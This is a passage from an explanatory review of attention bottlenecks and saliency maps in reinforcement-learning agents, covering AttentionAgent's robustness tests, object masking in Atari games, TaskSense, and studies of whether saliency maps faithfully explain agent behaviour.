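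The first test must recompute the selection after the pixels are changed. If the experimenter kept the ten positions fixed, the action could not change, and the test would only confirm how the agent is built. The changed pixels should also lie outside all ten selected patches, since neighbouring patches overlap. The new content may enter the top ten, which would show little except that the agent selects that kind of content. The result would be more informative if the new content stayed out of the top ten and the selection still changed.

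Tang and colleagues came close to this test when they altered the colours, textures and backgrounds of their two games. However, they mostly report scores, which can stay steady even when the selection changes, because an agent can drive a car equally well using different positions.

A test that permutes the order of the patches should change it only slightly. Each place in the ranking has its own weights in the LSTM, so almost any shuffle will alter the controller's output a little. Swapping two patches with nearly equal vote totals would be fairer, since such patches probably change places in ordinary play too. An effect might only mean that one kind of object always comes first and another second, as Pinto suggests is possible, so it would not prove that the order encodes a hidden message.

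Neither the main experiments with AttentionAgent nor Pinto's include this test. It is meaningless for the one-region agent, but it could be the most revealing of the four tests for the ten-region agent in Doom. With 11 regions on the screen, the choice of which one to leave out carries at most 3.5 bits of information, while the order of the other ten can carry up to 21.8 bits.

The most direct way to test whether AttentionAgent dodges fireballs would be to freeze the coordinates of patches on fireballs at their last values and let the other coordinates update normally. If the agent survived just as long, then the fireball patches, even if they look like sensible choices, would be irrelevant to its survival.

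A drop in the score would be harder to interpret, because unfamiliar inputs could also cause it. Using positions recorded in another episode would help, since the controller might really receive those lists. Training a new controller on frozen positions from the start would also be useful, as a counterpart to Wiegreffe and Pinter's equal-weights test. If that controller scored as well as the original, the task would not need selection.

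Neither Tang and colleagues nor Pinto ran a test with frozen or scrambled coordinates in their main experiments. The closest published test is by Murooka and colleagues, who corrected their robot's keypoints by hand.

Moving an object tests the ranking and the controller together, so the experimenter should record both the selected patches and the action. If the patches follow the object and the action changes accordingly, the agent is probably selecting the object and responding to its position, as the picture suggests. If the patches stay where they were, something else in that place received the votes.

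AttentionAgent's patches are 4 pixels apart, so if an object moves by 4 or 8 pixels in the resized frame, the new patches divide it exactly as the old ones did. A move of 2 pixels changes how the patches divide the object, which could alter the votes even though the object looks the same to a viewer.

The closest published experiment with AttentionAgent is the one in which Tang and colleagues drew a false lane beside the real road, although it added an object instead of moving one. The false lane affected both the patches and the car, which suggests that the selection and the steering respond to something the two lanes share. Mott and colleagues' fish is a similar test of soft attention. For DoomTakeCover, the equivalent would be to shift one fireball sideways in mid-flight and see whether the agent still steps out of the way.

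## Whether ignoring irrelevant input makes agents more robust

An agent that receives the shade of the grass as input while training on CarRacing may come to depend on it, even though it is irrelevant to driving. Tang and colleagues expected AttentionAgent to be less vulnerable to this because most of the image never reaches its controller. They tested this by changing the appearance of both games and running agents that had trained only on the originals.

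### Scores in six altered games

Tang and colleagues allowed only changes that left the task the same and hid nothing important. They made three versions of CarRacing:

- **Colours.** At the start of each episode, the game draws two random numbers between −0.2 and 0.2. It adds one to the colour values of the road and the other to those of the grass.
- **Bars.** A black bar covers each side of the screen, taking up less than a tenth of its width.
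- **Blob.** A red blob stays ahead of the car and to its right, where it covers little of the road because the track mostly turns left.

The tests also included three modified versions of DoomTakeCover, one with higher walls, one with a different floor texture, and one with a blue block of text near the top of the screen. Each agent played 100 episodes of each version without further training. The tables give average scores and standard deviations.

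| CarRacing | Original | Colours | Bars | Blob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttentionAgent | 914 ± 15 | 866 ± 112 | 900 ± 35 | 898 ± 53 |
| World model | 901 ± 37 | 655 ± 353 | 166 ± 137 | 446 ± 299 |
| GA | 859 ± 79 | 442 ± 362 | 675 ± 254 | 833 ± 135 |
| PPO | 865 ± 159 | 505 ± 464 | 615 ± 217 | 855 ± 172 |

| DoomTakeCover | Original | Higher walls | New floor | Text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttentionAgent | 1125 ± 589 | 934 ± 560 | 1120 ± 613 | 1035 ± 627 |
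| World model | 959 ± 564 | 243 ± 104 | 218 ± 69 | 240 ± 63 |

AttentionAgent kept at least 94% of its score in the modified versions of CarRacing and at least 83% in those of DoomTakeCover. The world model kept only 18% of its score when bars were added to CarRacing, and about a quarter in each modified version of DoomTakeCover.

The paper's claim that the conventional methods fail these tests is too broad. With the blob, PPO's score fell by 10 points and GA's by 26, and differences that small could be chance. AttentionAgent's score fell by 16. It scored highest with the blob, but it had also scored highest without it.

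PPO's result with changed colours is worse than the average suggests. A standard deviation of 464 is close to the largest possible for scores in this range, so the agent probably drove normally with some colours and hardly at all with others. The tables also seem to use results from only one trained agent per method, and an agent from another training run might have relied on different details of the picture.

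### Selection, size or positions

AttentionAgent selects patches of the image, has very few parameters, and passes only the selected patches' positions to its controller. Any of these features could have made it robust. Tang and colleagues credit the selection, but they did not test the three features separately.

Small size is the least convincing explanation, because among the other agents, smaller ones did not consistently score higher. GA has about ten times as many parameters as PPO, yet it scored higher with the bars. It also has the same architecture and number of parameters as the world model, which scored 166 with the bars, compared with GA's 675. Those two agents were trained differently. The world model's compression network learned to redraw screens recorded during random play, so training rewarded it for encoding anything visible, including details that are useless for driving.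 Evolution adjusted all of GA's parameters to improve the driving score. The world model's controller is also smaller than AttentionAgent's, but this did not protect it when the code it received changed.

Selecting patches by rank probably makes the agent more robust. If a change of colour raises or lowers many vote totals by similar amounts, the agent still selects the same ten patches. Tang and colleagues point out that measures based only on order have proved robust in other image-processing methods.

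Passing only the patches' positions to the controller probably helps too. When the road becomes lighter and the agent still selects the same patches, the controller receives the same 20 numbers as before. If it received the patches' pixels instead, most of its input would change with the colours, even though the selection had not changed. Training an agent whose controller receives pixels and repeating the tests would check this, but Tang and colleagues report no scores for such an agent.

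AttentionAgent's robustness in DoomTakeCover may have another explanation. Pinto suspected that the agent survives largely by moving in a steady rhythm. If so, a new floor would hardly affect it, because it would be making little use of the screen.

### A second road and a cat

Two further changes to CarRacing defeated AttentionAgent. In one, the car crossed over to the false lane and followed it. The agent has no representation of which road it is supposed to be on. Tang and colleagues attribute its robustness mostly to attending to the right thing, not to reasoning.

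For the other, they replaced the grass with YouTube videos. In their example, the car stopped while its selected patches were on a cat with a white belly. They give no score for the videos, but the same agent hardly drove when the background was random noise.

The false lane and the videos both satisfy the rule Tang and colleagues set for their main tests, since the real road stays visible and the task stays the same. The six versions in the tables were therefore mild examples of the changes the rule allows. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their changes were "catered to attention-based methods". They did not alter the objects the agent relies on, and they say AttentionAgent might do as badly as other methods, or worse, if those objects changed.

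The cat example shows a weakness of hard selection with a fixed number of places. The ranking gives high totals to certain patterns of colour, wherever they occur. Plain grass contains few such patterns, so the road edges easily rank among the top ten. A video may contain enough of them to fill all ten places, and the controller then receives no positions on the road. An agent with soft attention would still receive a weak signal from the road. AttentionAgent is therefore robust to irrelevant changes only when they do not compete for its ten places.

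These tests also don't cover unusual tracks with normal graphics. In the earlier test on two million random tracks, AttentionAgent had more very bad episodes than the world model, although it is more robust when the colours change.

### Masking everything except the objects

Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention*, tested a method called OCCAM that comes closer to separating selection from the removal of appearance. OCCAM does not learn what to select. Software finds the objects in each frame of an Atari game and draws a box around each one, and everything outside the boxes is blacked out before an ordinary convolutional network receives the frame. They compared several kinds of mask:

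- *Object masks* keep the pixels inside the boxes, so the network still receives each object's appearance.
- *Binary masks* fill every box with the same value, which leaves only positions and sizes.
- *Class masks* fill each box with a value for the type of object.
- *Planes* put each type of object in a separate black-and-white image.

Blüml and colleagues trained agents on 12 games using PPO, with three training runs for each kind of input. They then ran the agents in altered versions of the games without retraining. The table shows some of their results, with the score in the original game before the arrow. Each score is the average of the middle half of 30 episodes.

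| Change | Full picture | Object masks | Binary masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing, players in new colours | 96 → −2 | 97 → 77 | 99 → 96 |
| Breakout, paddle and ball redder | 290 → 52 | 324 → 171 | 360 → 349 |
| Freeway, all cars black | 32 → 23 | 33 → 22 | 33 → 33 |
| Riverraid, second set of colours | 7,849 → 393 | 7,939 → 7,674 | 8,077 → 8,179 |
| Riverraid, straight river | 7,849 → 6,689 | 7,939 → 2,904 | 8,077 → 2,705 |
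| Freeway, all cars stopped | 32 → 7 | 33 → 0 | 33 → 0 |

In the first four rows, only colours change. Removing the background was almost enough to make the agent robust in Riverraid. In Freeway it made no difference, and the agent became robust only when the mask also hid the cars' appearance. Boxing and Breakout fell in between. This suggests that giving AttentionAgent only positions as input contributes a good deal to its robustness, though these are different games and a different kind of agent.

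Simplifying the input can also introduce a weakness. In Amidar, a maze game, one variation turns the enemy warriors into pigs without changing how they behave. The score of the agent with the full picture went from 565 to 555, while the score of the agent with planes fell from 526 to 108. Planes depend on sorting objects into types, so an object that changes type may appear in the wrong image or in none.

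The masks also depend on accurate object detection, which the paper acknowledges. In these experiments, a toolkit made for Atari games supplied the objects. A robot working from a camera would have to detect objects itself, and any detection errors would become part of the agent's input.

### Easier games that agents fail

In Freeway, the player guides a chicken across a motorway. The game should be easy when the traffic is stationary, yet both masked agents scored zero with the cars stopped. Blüml and colleagues conclude that the agents had learned to rely on the way the cars usually move.

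*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of failure across many more agents. It introduced HackAtari, a collection of more than 224 variations on 33 Atari games, made by overwriting values in a game's memory while it runs. Most of the variations make a game easier or leave its difficulty unchanged. When an agent scores lower in an easier game, added difficulty can't explain the drop, which suggests that the agent had learned something other than the task.

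To check that the variations were easy, the researchers recruited about 130 people online. Each person practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, and then played a variation for 15. Average scores rose in 13 of the 15 games. They fell slightly in BankHeist, where the variation adds police cars but also raises the reward for a robbery, and clearly in Ms Pacman, where the variation changes the maze.

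Agents that learned from the full image mostly got worse. The best of them, IMPALA, lost more than half its score in 10 of the 15 games. It did better in some cases. With the cars stopped in Freeway, for example, its score rose from 33 to 35, while the PPO agent's fell from 31 to about 8.

The study also tested agents that received objects instead of pixels, including some with OCCAM's masks. Colour changes hardly affected them, but most performed much worse when the game's behaviour changed. The most robust of these, which used decision trees, lost less than 30% of their performance in nine of the 15 games. The comparison is not entirely even, because the masked agents had trained on 40 million frames and most of the others on 200 million.

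Masks remove only some of the information that an agent can wrongly rely on. A mask can stop an agent from relying on a car's colour, but the car's usual speed is still visible across frames, and a policy that depends on that speed scores well in training. In Pong, agents are known to follow the opponent's paddle instead of the ball. Object masks largely prevented this shortcut, even though they leave both paddles visible, but Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues report that the benefit was inconsistent across games.

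### Learning to ignore a moving background

OCCAM's designers decided in advance that objects matter and backgrounds do not. Islam and Huber (2026), in *TaskSense*, let the agent learn what to keep. They started from DreamerV3, an agent with a world model that normally learns by compressing each frame and redrawing it. Redrawing the whole frame forces the model to encode the background, so TaskSense covers parts of the image first:

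1. It divides the 64 by 64 pixel image into an 8 by 8 grid. A small network uses the agent's memory of earlier frames to give each cell a value between 0 and 1.
2. It multiplies the pixels in each cell by that value, which darkens the cells with low values. It also passes on the values themselves, so that the next layers can distinguish a darkened cell from a dark object.
3. The world model learns to redraw this darkened image instead of the original.

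During training, TaskSense samples each cell's attention value at random around the small network's output, so the world model trains on many partial views. The attention is soft, but it is applied before any other image processing, so each value corresponds to a specific square of the image.

A penalty on the average cell value encourages the agent to darken as much as possible. On its own, this penalty could lead it to darken the whole image. Islam and Huber prevent that with inverse dynamics, which means working out from two successive frames which action the agent took between them. A second small network makes this prediction, and training minimises its squared error. The prediction is only possible if the darkened images still contain the things that the agent's actions move. The full training objective is:

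L = L_dyn + L_rec + 0.1 L_sparse + L_inv

L_dyn is the prediction error and L_rec is the reconstruction error, both as in DreamerV3. L_sparse is the average cell value, and L_inv is the error in predicting the action.

Islam and Huber tested this on six simulated movement tasks, first with plain backgrounds and then with backgrounds that changed at every step to a different frame from a collection of real videos. The table gives average scores over five training runs.

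| Task | TaskSense, plain | DreamerV3, plain | TaskSense, videos | DreamerV3, videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole Swingup | 865 | 849 | 140 | 125 |
| Cheetah Run | 755 | 885 | 402 | 267 |
| Hopper Hop | 221 | 266 | 2 | 1 |
| Walker Stand | 977 | 977 | 972 | 966 |
| Walker Walk | 959 | 963 | 894 | 738 |
| Walker Run | 474 | 724 | 531 | 286 |
| **Average** | **708** | **777** | **490** | **397** |

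With video backgrounds, TaskSense scored higher than DreamerV3 in every task, but only three of the differences are large. Both agents failed almost completely at Hopper Hop and did badly at Cartpole Swingup, and they were about equal at Walker Stand. On plain backgrounds, TaskSense scored about 9% lower on average and 35% lower in Walker Run. The paper describes this as matching DreamerV3, which is generous. Learning to ignore input seems to have lowered TaskSense's scores when there was nothing to ignore.

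These agents also appear to have trained with the videos present, so the results measure how well an agent learns despite distraction. AttentionAgent had a harder test in this respect, because its videos appeared only after training.

Islam and Huber then tested the agent without inverse dynamics, and separately with fixed cell values instead of random ones, in two of the tasks with video backgrounds. Scores fell substantially in both cases, so selection alone did not produce the benefit. In Cheetah Run, the full agent's attention concentrated on the cheetah's legs, but without inverse dynamics it spread out over the picture.

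The paper describes a limitation that matters for safety: the input that reveals the agent's own actions is not always the input that determines its reward. A car pulling out of a side road does not move because of anything the agent did, so inverse dynamics gives the agent little reason to attend to it.

### When the ignored part matters

The OCCAM results for Riverraid show that masking can make agents less robust. In this game, the player flies a jet along a river without hitting the banks, but the masks remove the river because it is background. The masked agents still scored slightly higher than the agent with the full picture in the ordinary game, because the river always had the same course and they could learn where the banks were by playing. When Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues straightened the river, the masked agents scored between 2,705 and 2,932, compared with 6,689 for the agent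 that still received the river.

The training scores would not have revealed this, because "irrelevant" meant only "unnecessary in the scenes that occurred in training". The same applies to a learned selection, since training doesn't favor keeping input that never affected the reward.

Systems that receive all the input can also leave out something vital. In *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, Shin (2026) found this with language models and with models that process both text and images. Shin wrote 64 short descriptions of lung scans, each mentioning a small growth called a nodule and a second, life-threatening finding, such as a collapsed lung under pressure. The models received one of three instructions: give a detailed work-up of the nodule, report only the nodule, or report everything clinically significant.

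All four models in the main experiment mentioned the dangerous finding almost every time when asked to report everything. When asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, GPT-4o mentioned the finding in 8% of cases, GPT-4o mini in 9%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 48% and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 53%. None of them ever mentioned the finding when told to report only the nodule, which is the least surprising result because the instruction forbade it. The work-up result is more worrying, since a doctor could easily make such a request without meaning to exclude an emergency.

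Shin repeated the test with images, adding a yellow star or a faint disc to pictures of the chest and asking the models to count pairs of ribs. Both GPT-4o models left out the star every time, and the two Claude models mentioned it in about half the cases. When asked to describe everything, the models mentioned it in 79% to 96% of cases. In a further test on 24 of the text cases, GPT-5 left out the dangerous finding in every valid answer to either narrow instruction. Gemini 2.5 Pro left it out in nearly every valid answer, but Claude Opus 4.8 reported it in 83% to 96%. A larger model was therefore not reliably safer. The two language models that judged the answers were also tested in the main experiment, so human experts need to confirm the exact percentages.

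Shin compares this to the gorilla experiment, but the mechanism differs from both human inattentional blindness and an attention bottleneck. The same model, given the same input, can report the finding when the instruction allows it, so the instruction limits what the model includes in its answer, not the information available to it. Asking one narrow question about the nodule cut the average answer from 1,770 characters to 189, and the shorter answers left out the dangerous finding.

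AttentionAgent discards the unselected patches before its controller receives any input, so no instruction could recover what they contained. Shin gave a second model each narrow report from GPT-4o mini, together with the original description, and asked what the report had left out. The second model recovered all 24 missing findings and raised false alerts in 3 of 24 cases that had no second finding. A similar check for an agent with a bottleneck would need a separate component that receives the whole frame. That component's decisions would also need explaining, because the selected patches would no longer show everything that could affect the action.

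### Why robustness and interpretability are separate

An experimenter can measure robustness, or how well an agent performs when the scene changes, without knowing how the agent works. Interpretability is how much a person can learn about how the agent chooses its actions. A bottleneck may improve both, which makes it easy to treat one as evidence of the other.

AttentionAgent is not robust to the cat video, but its failure is easy to interpret. The car stops, and the ten white patches show that the controller is receiving positions on the cat and none on the road. PPO has no such display when it fails with changed colours, so a researcher would need another method to find the cause. A failure is easier to repair when its cause is visible.

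The agent with binary masks in Breakout is robust to new colours, but an ordinary convolutional network makes its decisions, so a viewer knows which boxes the network received but not how it combined them. IMPALA, whose input was not restricted, kept crossing the road when the traffic stopped.

A policy can be fragile even when a map of what matters to the agent highlights the right objects. In Pong, these maps highlight the ball and both paddles, as a person would expect. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues warn that this misleads viewers, because the agent uses the opponent's paddle to estimate where the ball is. The maps looked correct throughout, and researchers saw the dependence only when they changed how the opponent moved.

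## Saliency maps of trained agents and how they have been tested

Most agents have no bottleneck that selects parts of the frame, as AttentionAgent's does when it picks ten patches. Researchers instead apply a separate method to the trained agent to produce a saliency map, in which brighter areas are estimated to affect the agent's output more. These methods alter the image in different ways and measure different effects, so two maps of the same agent on the same frame can look quite different.

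### Gradients

The cheapest method reuses backpropagation, but keeps the weights fixed and calculates the effect of tiny changes in the pixels instead. Many Atari agents output Q(s,a), the future reward they expect from taking action a on screen s. Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, approximate this function near a particular screen s₀ by a linear formula:

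Q(s,a) ≈ wᵀs + b, where w = ∂Q(s,a)/∂s at s₀

The list w has one number per pixel, and the map shows these numbers as a picture. If a pixel's number is 0.3, brightening that pixel by 0.01 raises Q by about 0.003. Researchers also call the map a Jacobian map, after the mathematical name for a table of such slopes.

A gradient describes only the effect of tiny changes. A network may respond so strongly to the ball that dimming it slightly makes no difference, so the ball looks unimportant on the map even though removing it would greatly change the network's output. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017) add in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* that the pixel changes a gradient identifies often have no physical meaning and would produce images that the game never shows.

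### Blurring part of the frame

Greydanus and colleagues preferred to remove information from one small area and measure how much the output changes. To blur the area around pixel (i, j), they combine two versions of the frame:

Φ(I, i, j) = I ⊙ (1 − M) + A ⊙ M

I is the original frame and A is a blurred copy of it. The mask M is strongest at (i, j) and fades over several pixels, and ⊙ denotes pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The resulting frame is sharp except around (i, j). A grey square would also hide the ball, but it would add edges and a colour that the network might react to.

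The saliency of the area is then:

S(i, j) = ½ ‖π_u(I) − π_u(I′)‖²

I′ is the partly blurred frame, and π_u is the agent's list of action scores before softmax turns them into probabilities. The squared double bars mean that the differences between the two lists are squared and added up. Greydanus and colleagues repeated this at every fifth pixel of an 80 by 80 frame, which takes about 256 blurred copies. Their agents also estimate future reward, and the same procedure gives a separate map for that estimate.

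Suppose an agent in Breakout can move left, stay or move right. The scores in this example are invented.

| | Left | Stay | Right | Squared changes, added up | Saliency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original frame | 1.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 | | |
| Ball blurred | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.25 + 0 + 1 = 1.25 | 0.625 |
| Side wall blurred | 1.0 | 0.6 | 2.0 | 0 + 0.01 + 0 = 0.01 | 0.005 |
| Score display blurred | 2.0 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 | 1.5 |

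Softmax gives "right" a probability of 63% on the original frame. Blurring the ball lowers it to 31% and makes "left" the most likely action, so the ball's high saliency is justified. Blurring the score display raises all three action scores by 1, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. The score display is still the brightest area on the map, because the formula counts any change in the action scores, even one that doesn't affect the choice.

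The method also blurs only the current frame, so the ball may look unimportant now if an agent with memory computed its path a few frames ago.

### Masking objects and tracing relevance

Iyer and colleagues mask whole objects. Software finds each object by comparing the screen with stored pictures of it, and then paints over the object in the background colour to make a new screen s_o. The object's influence is:

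w = Q(s,a) − Q(s_o,a)

The value of w is positive when the agent's predicted reward is higher with the object there, as with a pellet in Ms Pacman, and negative when it is lower, as with a ghost. Blur maps lose this distinction because they square the changes.

SARFA, the method in *Explain Your Move* (2019), also perturbs the image but aims for more focused maps. It measures how far the probability of the chosen action falls and balances this against the effect on the other actions. In the invented example, it would give the score display a saliency of zero.

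Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) leaves the image alone. It starts with the network's output and distributes it backwards, layer by layer, until every pixel has a share. Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the general rule as:

R_i = Σ_j (q_ij / Σ_i′ q_i′j) R_j

R_j is the relevance of neuron j, and q_ij is the contribution to it from neuron i in the previous layer. If a neuron with a relevance of 6 received contributions of 2 and 1 from two earlier neurons, those neurons get relevances of 4 and 2. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer. Versions of LRP differ in what they count as a contribution, and some count only positive ones.

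### What researchers concluded from the maps

Greydanus and colleagues tested their blur maps on agents with a known shortcut. They trained agents to imitate an expert player and added a few pixels at the top of each frame that encoded the expert's most likely action. Control agents saw random values in the same place. Both kinds of agent played at least as well as human players, and the researchers could not tell them apart by watching them play. The maps clearly distinguished them in all three games, because the hint pixels were bright only in the maps of agents trained with the real hints.

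This is good evidence that a blur map can locate a shortcut, at least when the shortcut occupies its own part of the screen. Most of the paper's other interpretations had no such check. In Pong, for example, the map highlighted little except the agent's own paddle just before a winning shot. Greydanus and colleagues inferred that the agent had learned a fixed series of moves that beats this particular opponent. In Breakout, part of the wall at the far left lit up on the map and stayed bright while the agent dug a tunnel through it, which they described as a "tunneling mode".

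In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) examined how common such interpretations were. They reviewed 90 papers that cited the main saliency methods and found that 11 used saliency maps as evidence for a total of 46 claims about agents.

| Kind of map | Claims | Proposed an explanation of behaviour | Backed by further experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 21 | 19 | 0 |
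| Perturbation, such as blurring | 11 | 9 | 1 |
| Object | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Built-in attention | 9 | 8 | 0 |
| **Total** | **46** | **40** | **3** |

All 46 claims were based on the assumption that the agent was focusing on the bright areas. One of the three tested claims was that a Ms Pacman agent had memorised its route. The researchers who made this claim added a pellet right beside the usual path, and the agent went past without eating it.

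The nine claims about built-in attention, including those about the trip-wires in Space Invaders and Breakout, came from Mott and colleagues and from Nikulin and colleagues. Researchers were evidently no more likely to test what they saw in a map when it was built into the agent. Mott and colleagues did test a claim in their experiment with the fish, but it is not among the nine.

Atrey and colleagues also criticise claims that no experiment could refute. Their example is a diver in Seaquest that the agent supposedly "misunderstood as an enemy". That is a little harsh, since one could at least check whether the agent treats divers and enemies differently. But it is true that the claim, as written, doesn't say what would count against it. They recommend this form instead:

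{concepts X} are salient ⟹ the agent has learned {representation R}, resulting in {behaviour B}

For the Breakout tunnel, this becomes the claim that the bricks are salient, so the agent has learned to identify a partly complete tunnel and therefore moves the paddle to hit the ball towards it. An experimenter can test the claim in this form by changing the game.

### Changing the game instead of the pixels

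Blurring or masking produces a picture the game could never have rendered, so the network's reaction to it may not mean much. Atrey and colleagues therefore changed the state of the game and had the game render the new screen. They used Toybox, a reimplementation of several Atari games in which an experimenter can set every position. They trained agents for Breakout and the maze game Amidar, and made gradient, blur and object saliency maps of the same altered states.

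If the agent has learned to aim at tunnels, the bright area on the saliency map should follow a tunnel that moves. Researchers tested this by shifting the whole brick pattern sideways. The tunnel became less salient when it moved left and more salient when it moved right. The paddle was on the right, so they also moved the ball and paddle to the far left, and mirrored the scene. The bright area still did not follow the tunnel.

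This result is evidence against the claim that the agent aims at tunnels wherever they appear. The test measured saliency, not where the agent then sent the ball, so the agent may still aim at tunnels where it usually digs them.

**Altering the displayed score.** In Amidar, the score at the edge of the screen was often as bright on the maps as the player's own character. One possible explanation was that the agent used the score as a guide to how far along its usual route it was. Atrey and colleagues changed the displayed score in four ways:

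- They reset it to zero every 5 to 20 steps.
- They replaced it with a random number every 5 to 20 steps.
- They fixed it at one value for the whole game.
- They started it at 3,000 and made it count down.

They averaged 50 runs of each version over the first 1,000 steps. The agent played differently in all four versions and usually died earlier, but the score's brightness in the saliency map changed over time almost as it did in the normal game. With object maps, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency was between 0.041 and 0.274.

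The paper's main text calls all but one of these correlations insignificant, but its appendix gives p-values below 0.001 for three of the four. Those p-values are probably too low, because successive steps in a game are not independent. The relationship is weak in any case, since even a correlation of 0.274 accounts for less than 8% of the variation.

In this case, the maps correctly highlighted the score, since altering it affected how the agent played. But they couldn't show how the agent used the score or which changes to it would do the most harm.

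**Moving the enemies.** Atrey and colleagues tested whether enemies were more salient when they were closer to the player. The object maps had given viewers that impression, which suggested that the agent had learned to notice nearby enemies and avoid them. Over 1,000 frames of normal play, there was no consistent relationship between distance and saliency for the five enemies. When Atrey and colleagues then moved the enemies closer and farther away, saliency hardly changed, with correlations between −0.06 and 0.04.

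They report no correlation for the blur maps either, but their table shows a modest one in normal play, between −0.19 and −0.32, with closer enemies brighter. It mostly disappeared when they intervened to change the enemies' positions, and only one of the five enemies still showed a detectable effect, with a correlation of −0.13. Something else that tends to happen when enemies are close may have caused the correlation in normal play.

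These results don't prove that the agent ignores how close its enemies are, because an enemy could matter equally at every distance and still require a different action at each. Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for generating hypotheses but cannot confirm them. They tested two games and one training algorithm, which is a narrow basis for judging saliency maps in general but enough to show that a natural interpretation can be wrong.

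### Randomising the network

A more basic test is whether a map depends at all on what the network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the learned weights of image classifiers with random ones, starting at the output and working back towards the input. The network soon loses its ability to recognise a bird, so a map that explains how it recognised one should change completely.

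Plain gradient maps changed when the network's weights were changed, and so did maps from GradCAM, which makes a coarse map from the last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values during the backward pass, gave almost the same maps regardless of the weights. These maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness without a trained network. They also looked like sensible explanations, because people expect a bird classifier to use the edges of a bird.

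Some methods fell in between. Integrated gradients add up the gradients over a series of images from a blank one to the real one, then multiply the sum by the real image. When Adebayo and colleagues randomised many layers, the outline of the bird stayed visible, although the signs of the values were scrambled almost at once. Multiplying an image by random numbers leaves its outlines visible, especially against a black background, where the product is always zero.

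In a second test, they trained networks on shuffled labels. Such a network can memorise its training images but learns nothing about what they have in common. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of each handwritten digit.

LRP has a similar weakness. In *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019), LRP maps still showed the structure of a bird after the weights in several blocks of layers were randomized.

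*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) treats the tests as a causal experiment and argues that the task itself can confound the result. On a set of custom tasks, guided backpropagation and plain gradients did equally well. Failing the test on one kind of image is therefore not conclusive evidence against a method. Passing is also weak evidence in its favor, because a map can depend on the weights and still misrepresent what they do.

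### The same tests on Atari agents

In *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, Huber, Limmer and André (2021) ran the weight test on agents for Ms Pacman, Space Invaders, Frostbite and Breakout, using 1,000 states from each game. They compared five methods that perturb the image, including SARFA and Greydanus and colleagues' blur.

Most of the maps changed as they should. The clearest exception was the blur map, which changed little when the output layer had random weights, even though that layer has the most direct effect on the choice of action. Huber and colleagues tried replacing the blur with black circles, which made little difference. They also tried measuring only the score of the chosen action, instead of all the scores, and this made the map depend far more on the weights. The fault was therefore in the formula rather than the blur, and it also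 makes the score display so bright in the invented example above.

They also tested whether the bright pixels affect the agent's output. They covered the whole screen with black or random noise, uncovered it 84 pixels at a time, starting with the most salient, and measured how quickly the agent's original output returned. If a map is accurate, the output should return sooner than when the pixels are uncovered in random order.

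Most maps did better than random order with a black cover, sometimes by a wide margin. In Frostbite, a map made by hiding squares of the screen scored 5.65 on the agent's estimate of future reward, compared with 0.51 for random order. The maps did poorly with a noise cover. In Frostbite and Space Invaders, random order restored the agent's preference for its chosen action better than any map in the main comparison.

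The results depended heavily on the colour used to cover pixels. Maps that Huber and colleagues made with black squares did well in the black test and badly in the noise test, while maps made with grey squares did the reverse. A high score may therefore be partly due to the map and the test hiding pixels in the same way. Huber and colleagues had also tuned the methods on this measure, trying 4,918 combinations of settings, and still found none that did well throughout.

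They did find that hiding squares worked best for showing what affects the agent's estimate of future reward, and SARFA for showing what affects its choice between actions. None of the SARFA maps they looked at marked the score display, while maps from the other methods regularly did. A viewer who doesn't know which of the two a map measures can easily mistake something that only affects the reward estimate for a reason the agent chose an action.

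### Tracking saliency through training

Beylier and colleagues designed their method with both lines of criticism in mind. Instead of interpreting single pictures, they define objects in advance, such as the ball, the paddle and the bricks, and add up the saliency of the pixels in each. Their main results use LRP, which they apply in two steps, through the network's last hidden layer:

h(o) = (1/N) Σ_x Σ_k R_k(x) · R_o^(k)(x)

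For each image x, R_k is the relevance that neuron k receives from the output, and R_o^(k) is the share of that neuron's relevance that goes back to the pixels of object o. The inner sum covers the neurons that together hold 90% of the relevance, and the outer sum covers N = 50 images. This gives a profile with one number per object, which the paper calls attention, although the agents have no attention mechanism.

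The 50 images stay the same throughout training, so any change in a profile must come from the weights. The method also includes something like the weight test, because the first profile comes from a network with random weights. Beylier and colleagues then compare profiles between agents trained under different conditions, check them against the agents' behaviour, and repeat the analysis with other kinds of map.

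### Bricks, balls and buttons

In Breakout, they trained ten agents with each of four algorithms. DQN and QR-DQN store past play in a replay buffer and train on it repeatedly, while A2C and PPO learn only from recent play. At first, saliency in all the agents moved from the bricks and the score display to the ball and paddle, before scores had risen much. Later, the bricks' share of the saliency rose again to about 60% in DQN and QR-DQN agents but stayed at about 20% in A2C and PPO agents.

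If the profiles are right, changing the colour of the bricks should hurt DQN and QR-DQN most. Beylier and colleagues measured the relative change in score:

Δr = (score in the altered game − normal score) / normal score

The DQN and QR-DQN agents came close to −1, which means they lost nearly everything, while A2C and PPO stayed near 0. Recolouring a similar number of pixels in the score display and the wall above the bricks did not measurably affect any of the agents.

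To look for the cause, they also trained DQN and QR-DQN with replay buffers of different sizes. The saliency of the bricks rose from about 25% with small buffers to about 60% with large ones. DQN agents with small buffers also coped better with recoloured bricks. The effect was less clear for QR-DQN, and each setting had only three agents.

A2C and PPO are robust here only to changes in something they use little. In Breakout, the performance of OCCAM's full-picture PPO agent collapsed when the paddle and ball became redder, which fits these profiles well.

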